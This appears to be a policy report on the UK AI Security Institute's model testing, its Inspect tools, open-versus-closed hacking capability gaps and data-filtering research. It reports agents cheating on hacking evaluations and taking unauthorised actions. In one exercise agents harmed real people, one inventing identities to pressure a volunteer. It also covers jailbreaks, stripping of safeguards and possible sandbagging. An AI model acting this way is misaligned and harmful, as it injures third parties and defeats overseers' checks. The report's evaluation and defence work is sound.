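| What the developer can do about a bad result | Delay, filter, restrict customers or withdraw the model | Publish a safer version, which users can ignore |
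| What others can do | Prepare before launch, if AISI or the developer warns them | Prepare while attackers may already have the model |
| Who must act on the result | Nobody | Nobody |

AISI has better access to open-weight models than to closed ones, but its findings about them can change less. During the 17 days when it could not count on early access to new American models, it could still have tested any Chinese model with published weights.

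The Kimi K3 assessment was close to the second case. On 17 July 2026 Moonshot was promoting the model at a conference in Shanghai. Six days later AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that they found K3 well behind the leading American models. The result was reassuring. Had K3 matched those models, the two institutes could have issued a warning just as quickly, but Moonshot would have had no duty to act on it.

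Some developers offer a model through their own service before they publish the weights. This gives testers time to find problems that could still affect the decision to publish. But the developer decides how long testers have, and the service includes the developer's filters, which will no longer be there once the weights are public.

A developer can reverse its decision to release a closed model only if the weights have also stayed secret. Butcher reported that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, warned in October 2026 that the leading companies could not prevent a hostile state from stealing their models. Pre-release testing followed by a limited launch therefore gives only partial protection if the company's security is weak.

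Tests of closed models also give early warning of what open models may be able to do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found in summer 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held for the network attack that Mythos first completed in April, an open-weight model could be expected to manage it between August and November, giving defenders at least four months' notice. The September dispute therefore matters for open-weight models too, because if AISI loses early access to closed models, it also loses some of its warning time for the open models that follow.

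### The case for testing first and legislating later

Successive governments have defended this arrangement as the sensible order in which to do things. The case for testing is stronger on some of their premises than on others.

The founding document said that governments would need to understand AI better than they did in 2023 to regulate it effectively. There is plenty of support for this claim. For instance, an early law that set limits by the computing power used in training could have missed a dangerous model trained with little of it. But Parliament could require companies to hand over models for testing without first knowing what the tests would find, and such a law would improve the government's understanding. Limited understanding is therefore a reason to delay technical limits on models, but a much weaker reason to delay making access compulsory.

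Testing also has to supply the understanding that is missing, and AISI has done a good deal of this work. Its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. In August 2026 AISI's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory, which may have contributed to Narayan's decision the next month to fund a response to such incidents.

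Tests can understate what a model can do. The AI Safety Institute's founding document acknowledged this "evaluation-capability gap" and made it a subject for research. In 2024 the institute also said that its tests were preliminary and were not a comprehensive assessment of safety. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can also miss one, so these limits matter more if ministers treat a good result as permission to do nothing.

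The argument also depends on developers cooperating without a legal duty. They have some incentive to do so, because AISI offers free expert scrutiny and access to government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and because a public refusal looks bad. These incentives were mostly enough for nearly three years, but in September 2026 pressure from a developer's own government outweighed them.

A British law would not fully solve that problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if the US government forbade an American company to share the model for testing, the company might launch it only in other countries. The law would have even less power over a Chinese company that has no British business and publishes its model weights on an American website. AISI can test published weights without compulsory access, so compulsory access would help with open-weight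 models only if it applied before publication and the developer had a reason to obey.

Someone then has to act on a bad result. Companies sometimes do, and they have commercial reasons not to launch a model that causes a scandal. But a company under pressure from a competitor also has reasons to launch, and it interprets the result for itself. Defenders of the present approach can reply that binding thresholds would be premature, because nobody knows how to translate three successes in ten simulated attacks into an expected number of real ones. That is a fair point about the science, but a less persuasive reason for having no procedure at all. The government could require a company to answer AISI's findings in writing before releasing a model, without fixing any score in advance.

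Ministers have moved away from powers of this kind. In March 2025, asked about regulatory powers for AISI, the minister Feryal Clark cited the government's "ambition" to legislate on the most powerful systems (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Asked about statutory powers that July, she said that expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (answer headed *AI Security Institute*). Baroness Lloyd of Effra took the same position on most systems in October, when a peer asked whether AISI would gain binding functions (separate answer, also headed *AI Security Institute*).

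Point-of-use rules barely apply to a developer that only publishes weights, and a regulator is unlikely to deter a criminal who runs the model at home. These rules therefore make no one responsible for acting on AISI's findings about misuse.

Finally, the case assumes that waiting does little harm, because Parliament can legislate once it has the evidence. This is plausible for closed models, since a law passed in 2028 could apply to every closed model still on sale, and developers could change or withdraw those models to comply. The assumption is much weaker for open weights. The same law could govern new releases and British hosting companies, but not copies already downloaded, including those of any model that AISI had found dangerous.

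Supporters of waiting can still argue that the open models released so far are not dangerous enough to justify a law, and that early restrictions would give up real benefits to prevent a harm that may not come. The K3 result is some evidence for their view. But they have to make the argument again for each stronger model, and it holds only while no open model is capable enough to make a recall worth having.

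## Publishing the test tools

AISI cannot make a developer hand over a model, but it controls its own software and has given much of it away. On 10 May 2024 it released Inspect, its testing program, as open source. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) describes Inspect as the first safety-testing platform that a state-backed body has released for general use. AISI's package listing, *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), shows that Inspect has the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice.

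The government wanted start-ups, universities, AI developers and other governments to test models in a consistent way. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, also wanted to give something back to open-source developers, and he named OLMo and two similarly open projects, GPT-NeoX and Pythia. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said "I have open sourced Inspect". She and Hogarth were announcing test software and took no position on whether companies should publish powerful models.

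### From a question to a score

A test in Inspect has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a list of questions, each paired with the right answer or with guidance for marking. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model. It may be a single request or an agent that uses software tools over many steps. The scorer marks the model's answer against the right answer or the guidance.

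An early version of AISI's documentation, *Inspect*, used a harmless dataset based on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists give children to check whether they understand that other people can hold false beliefs. Suppose a tester asks a model 20 such questions. The table shows three of them. The question about Noah and all the model's answers are invented for illustration.

| Question, in brief | Target | Model's answer | Mark |
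|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe moves the boots from the bathtub to the pantry. Where were they at the beginning? | Bathtub | "They were in the bathtub." | 1 |
| Hannah moves a sweater from the bucket to the pantry after Noah leaves. Where will Hannah look for it? | Pantry | "The pantry" | 1 |
| Where will Noah look for the sweater? | Bucket | "The pantry" | 0 |

AISI's solver for this example tells the model to reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its own answer. The scorer sends the answer to a model for marking, because a simple text comparison could mark "They were in the bathtub" as wrong. In the current version of Inspect, according to the newer documentation, also called *Inspect*, the model under test marks its own work unless the tester names a different one, as a careful tester would. For its own tests, AISI calibrates these automatic markers against scores from human experts.

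If the model gets 16 of the 20 questions right, it scores 80%. Another 20 questions of the same kind would probably give a different score. The standard error estimates the size of that variation, which here is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.09, or about 9 percentage points.

Inspect can also report a range that should contain the model's true score 95% of the time. The usual method works badly on short tests. For a model that gets 18 of 20 right, it gives a range of 76% to 104%. In AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, a guide for users, the institute recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong marks because it can never go above 100% or below zero:

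(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. The model with 16 correct answers has a range of 58% to 92%, and the one with 18 has a range of 70% to 97%. A test this short cannot show which model is better. If the first model scored 80% on 500 questions, its range would narrow to 76–83%.

The range accounts only for chance in the choice of questions, not for marking errors. It is also too narrow if the questions resemble one another. Twenty questions about four stories, five on each, carry less information than twenty unrelated ones, and Inspect has a setting that corrects for this.

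Testers with the same software and the same answers can also publish very different scores if they count repeated attempts differently. AISI gave each model ten attempts at most of the tasks in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its review of two years of testing. When a model solves a task in three of ten attempts, Inspect gives it 0.3 if the tester takes the average, 0 if the tester takes the most common result, and 1 if the tester keeps the best. The average is the natural choice for a quiz, but the best result may matter more for a cyberattack, since an attacker can often try again.

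### What AISI added

Someone who installs Inspect still needs tests to run on it. Inspect Evals, a shared collection, began in 2024 as a set of examples. AISI developed it with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. Many organisations had been writing their own versions of the same tests, which duplicated work and left nobody to review it, as Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals*. (JJ Allaire created Inspect and went on to found Meridian Labs, which now develops it with AISI.)

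*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), a paper about running the collection, reports that it had more than 70 evaluations by July 2025. By May 2026 it had more than 120, containing over 200 separate tasks, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. AISI's figure of "200+" evaluations probably counts the tasks.

By then the maintainers could no longer check every submission. On 8 May 2026 they stopped accepting code for new tests and turned the collection into a register. Contributors now keep a test in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it. Most quality checks no longer block a submission, though users can see the results. This makes it easier to share a test, but being listed does not guarantee that a test is good. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the collection.

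Tests of agents also need a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, because an agent runs commands that nobody has checked beforehand. In August 2025 AISI published tools that confine those commands to a sandbox. Inspect runs outside it and passes the agent's commands in. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, AISI lists three things for testers to restrict: the tools an agent can use, its ability to break into the machine that hosts the sandbox, and its contact with outside networks.

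A year later one of AISI's own tests showed how much depends on those settings. In July 2026 agents in a hacking exercise acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. One agent invented false identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, so they had not escaped from their sandboxes. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Anyone can copy the sandbox, but each tester has to judge how tightly to restrict it, and AISI admitted that it had not revisited its judgement quickly enough as models improved.

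The AISI Engineering Playbook, published on 18 June 2026, has five parts, two of which cover Inspect and the sandboxes. The others cover managing and auditing requests to model developers, giving researchers machines and data, and running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. The last of these is the most relevant to open weights because it helps an organisation test a large model without going through a hosting company. AISI suggested that organisations could use the playbook as a plan for "building their own AISI".

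Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. METR built its testing platform on top of Inspect, and AISI helped both organisations and CAISI to adopt the sandboxes. Anthropic and Hugging Face have written extensions for Inspect. More than 50 people had contributed code by late 2024 and more than 240 by June 2026. Most of this evidence comes from AISI, and the number of contributors does not measure how many organisations rely on the software. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri reported that several other national institutes use Inspect.

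### What AISI holds back

Whether to publish test software, test questions and results, and model weights are separate decisions, so an organisation can be open about one and secretive about another without contradicting itself. Developers decide about weights, while AISI decides about the software, questions and results, and has been far more open with the software than with the rest.

The AI Security Institute built its chemistry and biology tests privately, and each has more than 280 open-ended questions. In its trends review, it described what the questions cover and how people with PhDs scored on them, but withheld the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. A good question about a dangerous procedure could teach readers something about that procedure if it were published with its marking guide.

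Keeping test questions secret also protects the accuracy of the results. Public questions end up in training data, a problem that the maintainers of Inspect Evals also face. A model that has memorised the answers will look more capable than it is. A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could train it to fail the questions that the developer expected. Some questions may also draw on state secrets.

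AISI leaves companies' confidential information out of the results it publishes. It based the trends review on more than 30 models but combined their results to show the general direction, and said the review did not compare particular models or developers. It sometimes names a model, as it did with Kimi K3.

Outsiders can now read the code that calculates AISI's scores, but they cannot check the private questions behind those scores. This is awkward for AISI, which officials created partly to check results that outsiders could not. Joint testing with CAISI gives some protection against mistakes, but CAISI is also a government body.

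AISI has also tried to keep its questions from the companies it tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by its staff, mentions guarantees that a developer would not log AISI's requests. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a technical method that AISI tried with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. They put a model and a set of biology questions into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can prove which code it has run. Anthropic could read the testing code but not the questions, and AISI could not see the weights. The test took under two hours, but it used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and public questions, so it showed only that the method works at small scale.

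With an open-weight model the problem disappears, because the developer never sees a question.

### What outsiders can repeat

Whether someone outside government can check a test depends on both the model and the questions.

| Model | Published questions | AISI's private questions |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Anyone with the hardware can run the test, with safeguards removed | AISI and any partner it chooses |
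| Closed, on public sale | Any customer can run the test, usually with the developer's filters on | AISI, sometimes with the filters off |
| Closed, not on public sale | Only testers the developer admits | AISI, if the developer agrees |

Open tools help most with open-weight models. A university can download the model, install Inspect, run a public test and publish everything needed to repeat it. Another group can then repeat the test on the same file a year later. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* cites an example of such work, an independent safety evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an earlier Moonshot model.

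Customers can also use Inspect on closed models, since it connects to more than 20 providers, but they may not be testing the same versions as AISI. In the July exercise, AISI used versions that customers could not buy, with the developers' hacking filters switched off. A customer who ran the same exercise through the public service could get a lower score because a filter blocked some requests. That score would be useful evidence about the product but weak evidence about the underlying model. A developer can also change the service between tests.

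Inspect does not help with testing a closed model that is not on public sale unless the developer gives permission. It also could not make up for the early access that AISI lost in September 2026.

Inspect also covers only part of what AISI does. In 2024 AISI described staged testing that starts with automated tests, which take a few days. Worrying results lead to red teaming and uplift studies, which can take several weeks. A university with Inspect and an open model can run the automated tests cheaply, but it has to find its own experts and volunteers for the rest.

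Researchers can attack open-weight models as much as they like and publish what they find, while much of the comparable work on closed models stays with AISI and the developers. If open models have more published faults, the reason may only be that more people were able to look for them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should rely less on privileged access and that Inspect could become the standard tool for a British industry of testing firms. A common tool would make it cheaper to start such a firm and easier for firms to compare results. These firms could test open-weight models immediately. To test a closed model before its launch, they would need the developer's permission, as AISI does now, and they would have less to offer in return because they lack the government's secret knowledge.

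## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The open-closed gap is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months for hacking. Estimates using other tests or ways of counting range from about two to ten months.

### Reading a lag off release dates

To measure the gap, a tester needs a test that both kinds of model have taken and the release date of each model. A developer who publishes as yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the rule as a formula:

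gap = D − T

D is the date of the open-weight release, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had a score at least as high.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used this rule to calculate the lag in days. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3, scored 337 on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model on public sale to reach that level. Moonshot caught up 64 days later, when it published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight model had done better in the 29 days since. Anthropic had meanwhile raised the closed frontier to 368 with Fable 5.2.

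A tester can also start from a closed model and count forward to when an open-weight model matches it, as AISI has done. Suppose closed models score 40 in January and 60 in May, and an open-weight model scores 55 in September. Counting back from September, the first closed model to reach 55 is the one from May, so the gap is four months. Counting forward, the open-weight model has overtaken January's closed model after eight months, and no open-weight model has yet matched May's.

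All of these figures depend on public release dates. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lag is longer.

### Four months or eight

AISI published its first estimate in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the government released on 18 December 2025 (*Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in general ability by four to eight months, and that the gap had narrowed over two years. Most of the report covers AISI's own tests, but AISI took this estimate from outside data.

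The four-month figure came from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines eight tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and languages. The eight-month figure came from METR, which measures the longest task a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long a person would need. AISI treated eight months as an upper bound.

AISI suggested two reasons for the difference. Developers trailing the leaders may tune their models for well-known tests, in which case the four-month figure would understate the gap. Or open models may struggle more than closed ones with long tasks, in which case the gap would depend on the kind of work. The second possibility matters more for security, since a serious cyberattack is a long task.

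Some of the closed models in AISI's charts had no open match by the third quarter of 2025. An average lag calculated only from the matched models would therefore be too short, because it would leave out the models that take longest to match.

According to AISI, the gap narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, but whether it kept narrowing after that depended on the test. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published a month before AISI's report, said only that open-weight models lagged by less than a year.

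### The July 2026 study of hacking

In July 2026 AISI published a comparison based on two kinds of test that it ran itself. It chose two open-weight models from Chinese companies that were candidates for the strongest at hacking when they came out: GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, also called Zhipu, and V4-Pro from DeepSeek.

The narrow tasks each test one skill, such as finding a weakness in a program. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks to compare the results with those of older models. It rated 18 of these as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with ten years or more in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

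The cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. The main one, "The Last Ones", is the 32-step exercise that Mythos first completed in April. It has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and measured the average number of steps completed.

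| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Level with Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Level with Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, four months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. Because these dates give only the month, the lag could be anywhere from just over three months to almost five. Clark (2026) puts it at 4.3 months in *Import AI 465*, using AISI's chart. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 only reached the level of Opus 4.5, which dates from November 2025. The choice of test alone therefore changed the estimated lag by almost three months.

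The last row of the table does not fit AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the range than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on that test is therefore at least seven months. AISI treated its range results as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has fewer ranges. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

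### How firm the figure is

With only seventy tasks, the choice of tasks gives a score a standard error of up to √(0.25 ÷ 70) ≈ 0.06, or six percentage points. Dividing that by the rate at which closed models are improving converts it into months. If they gained three points a month (a number chosen for illustration), six points would equal two months of progress. The real error is probably smaller, because every model attempted the same tasks.

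AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not adapt its set-up to get the best out of them. In an experiment for the Trends Report, two weeks of such work on the instructions and tools around one leading model raised its score on hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

The token limit is another possible source of error. In separate work in 2026, AISI found that raising such limits changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the frontier seems to move. For the July study, it repeated the narrow tests with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. This is good evidence that the four- and five-month figures do not depend on the limit. In July, AISI also reported finding models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which could distort a comparison if some models cheat more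 than others.

The evidence that the gap has narrowed is weaker than the evidence that it exists. The earlier estimate of six to ten months comes from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and AISI has not published those tests in detail. The 2026 estimate is based on two models, and the two ranges overlap between six and seven months.

A shorter lag also doesn't necessarily mean that open models are closer in ability. AISI estimated in the Trends Report that the length of hacking tasks a model could complete was doubling at least every eight months. If task length doubles every d months and the gap is g months, the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(g/d) times as long as the best open one. An eight-month gap and an eight-month doubling time give a factor of 2. A gap of five and a half months, the middle of the 2026 range, also gives a factor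 of 2 if task length doubles every five and a half months, and about 2.6 if it doubles every four. AISI has since reported that the doubling time has shortened to a few months, so open models may have fallen further behind in ability while the lag in months shrank.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way once Moonshot published the weights. It first assessed the model jointly with CAISI through a hosted service that limited the tests they could run. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, published the results on 23 July and updated them on 12 August.

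ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards turning a known flaw into a working attack, using 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

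On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole range in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable closed model had completed it in seven of ten. The 95% Wilson intervals for the true success rates are 2% to 40% for K3 and 40% to 89% for the closed model.

The lag here depends on what counts as catching up. If one complete attack is enough, K3 was about three months behind Mythos, a shorter lag than the four to seven months AISI had measured. If an open-weight model has to succeed as reliably as the best closed ones, K3 had not caught up. The date of the first success is probably the safer measure for defenders, because at K3's observed success rate, ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

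K3 was much closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. Raschka found it 95 days behind on the general index when its weights came out. The Decoder suggests distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, as a possible reason for K3's weakness at hacking, though nobody outside Moonshot can easily check this. If that is right, closed developers that refuse hacking requests may also be limiting what their imitators learn.

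Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, soon overtook K3. On 17 September CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier, because both can build complete attacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in making a free competitor look dangerous, but independent testers also rated the model highly. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model but still behind the leading models.

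The research group Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind closed models on its index of hacking ability (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes this as the distance from "today's" best open-weight model. Six to seven months before that date is late March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch and Anthropic may therefore agree about the model and differ mainly in the date they count from.

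AISI's blog entries up to late October 2026 include no second study of the gap, and closed models have improved since the first. At the start of December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no deliberately planted way in.

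### What the months are worth to defenders

In the Trends Report, AISI used the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and criminals being able to use it. The open-closed gap is a rough estimate of its length. Between April and September, Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That gave defenders a head start, but someone still has to write the fixes, and every organisation that uses the software has to install them.

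For anyone who cannot use the closed model, the buffer is also shorter than the gap. A hospital outside Glasswing had to wait for its suppliers to act, and a supplier that heard about the new ability in July had a buffer of two months instead of five.

Criminals can also misuse closed models before open-weight models catch up. By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but the work had begun to take longer. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to jailbreak one leading model for biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Closed release therefore makes misuse slower and rarer but does not prevent it.

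An open-weight model that matches a closed one on a test is usually riskier, because the tests measure ability and users can remove the open model's safeguards. Often the safeguards are so weak that users hardly need to remove them. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the task, and K3's safeguards did not stop it attempting any of the attacks in the joint assessment. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of those techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

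### Fraud and the "uncensored" models

An AISI study of fraud shows how much safeguards can matter compared with raw ability. In February 2026, Mai, Gausen and colleagues tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of a company's chief executive in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios. The researchers wrote versions of each crime for three kinds of offender, and for each version two sets of 12 questions, one openly criminal and one that hid its purpose. They put these 216 questions to the models under various settings and scored 20,088 answers.

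A separate model marked each answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. The first measured how directly a criminal could use the answer, with 1 for a refusal, 2 for generic information, 3 for a draft that needed more work, and 4 for ready-to-use material. The second measured how far the answer went beyond what a web search would find. Most answers were of little use, with 88.5% scoring 1 or 2 on the first scale and 67.5% on the second.

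Two of the 14 were "uncensored" models, meaning open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards. They gave ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of answers, against 5.6% across all the models. An uncensored version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, had the highest predicted score for usable help. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable closed model, had the lowest. For this kind of crime, a weak model that complied was more useful to a criminal than a strong one that refused, so comparing the models by ability would have given the wrong impression of which helped criminals more.

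The study tested only two uncensored models and did not include the original version of either, so it can't separate the effect of removing the safeguards from other differences between the models. It also did not test web searching directly, and instead had experts judge what a search would have found. On the usability scale, agreement between the marking model and human experts was slightly lower than agreement among the experts (0.72 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). The AI Security Institute concluded that text models gave limited practical help with fraud, but noted that it had not tested images, audio or video, which many newer scams rely on.

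### From test scores to harm

Matching a closed model's test score is also weak evidence of how much damage an open-weight model will do. In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI and CAISI concluded from K3's one success that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it and gave it a way in. That is serious for a small firm with poor security, but it doesn't show that K3 could break into a bank.

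The July study covers only hacking, and AISI warned against applying its results to other abilities. There is therefore no comparable published figure for biology. In AISI's Trends Report, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virus experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. AISI did not say how far behind an open-weight model would be on the same task.

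Developers could also widen the gap on purpose by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. An open-weight model might then match a closed one on general tests but still do badly on biology or hacking. AISI reported early evidence in the Trends Report that filtering can work without harming useful abilities. In October 2026 it found that filtering was effective in open-weight protein models, but that the effect might not survive further training by users. Because a single estimate of the lag would miss such differences, there is reason to measure each dangerous ability separately.

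Large open-weight models are expensive to run on one's own hardware but much cheaper to use through a hosting service. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, says that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its file takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which would barely fit on eight specialist chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. For hosted access, AISI estimated that a full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus, although repetition doesn't help with a step that the model can never complete. On tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

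## Research on making open weights safer to release

Safeguards researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) study what a developer could do to a model before publishing it so that the release does less harm. They set out the problem in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, which AISI posted on 29 August 2025, after several developers had published strong reasoning models that summer.

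AISI called open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" and said they let many more people look for faults. It also conceded that no current method gives a hard guarantee of safety. Any protection that remains after publication must be built into the weights beforehand or come from the decision about whether to publish them.

The researchers rated a range of methods, calling the ratings best guesses, and singled out two as especially important. A developer can lower the risk by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. An auditor with full access to the weights can then retrain the model, much as officials had recommended in 2023, to show the developer whether the risk is low enough.

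### Refusals, filters and tamper resistance

The external filters that protect a closed model are little use for an open-weight one, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave them switched off. A model trained to refuse certain requests keeps that training when downloaded, but it also keeps the knowledge it was trained to withhold. Refusal training seems to add only a thin layer over what the model has already learned, and a little more training removes it. AISI said that dozens of examples and a few minutes were enough, even against techniques designed to prevent this. A company can also remove the refusals by accident while adapting a model to its own documents.

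A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it still works after someone has modified the weights. To measure this, researchers retrain the model on the forbidden subject, as an attacker would, and count how many steps (small adjustments of the weights), tokens or dollars it takes to bring the ability back.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) is a survey by 22 researchers, four of whom work at AISI. They accept that enough retraining on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removing it laborious. For safeguards added after the main training, the best resistance that independent testers had confirmed was several hundred retraining steps.

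This poor record led some researchers to look at pretraining, the long first phase in which a model picks up most of its knowledge by learning to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. If the dangerous documents are left out of the collection, the model has no dangerous knowledge to suppress.

### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this idea with AISI and the University of Oxford. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in what the researchers removed from the training data and which safeguards they added afterwards.

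As a stand-in for weapons knowledge, the researchers used biology that someone planning an attack would need to know but that is fairly harmless in itself. They checked every document against a list of about 6,000 technical terms. The "strong" filter removed any document containing two or more of the terms, which excluded 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The "weak" filter worked the same way in the main phase, but in the final phase it sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored those it judged harmless and reduced the share removed to 5.0%. Even the most elaborate version added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

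One comparison model had no filtering. The others had circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. Some of these also had extra training against simulated attacks. In earlier studies, circuit breaking had been among the strongest safeguards added late in development.

A model could score 46% on the existing test of this knowledge by always picking the longest answer. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer without reading them, and wrote a second version in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side. Guessing scores about 25% on either version. They measured general ability as the average score on four standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

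| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, so "deep ignorance" describes the first result better than the second. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice and slightly worse with the options hidden.

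Removing nearly a tenth of the documents barely reduced the model's general ability, and the small gain under the weak filter is probably due to chance. But the claim of no side effects applies only to abilities outside biology. A hospital laboratory that wanted an open model for virology would presumably find its knowledge lacking.

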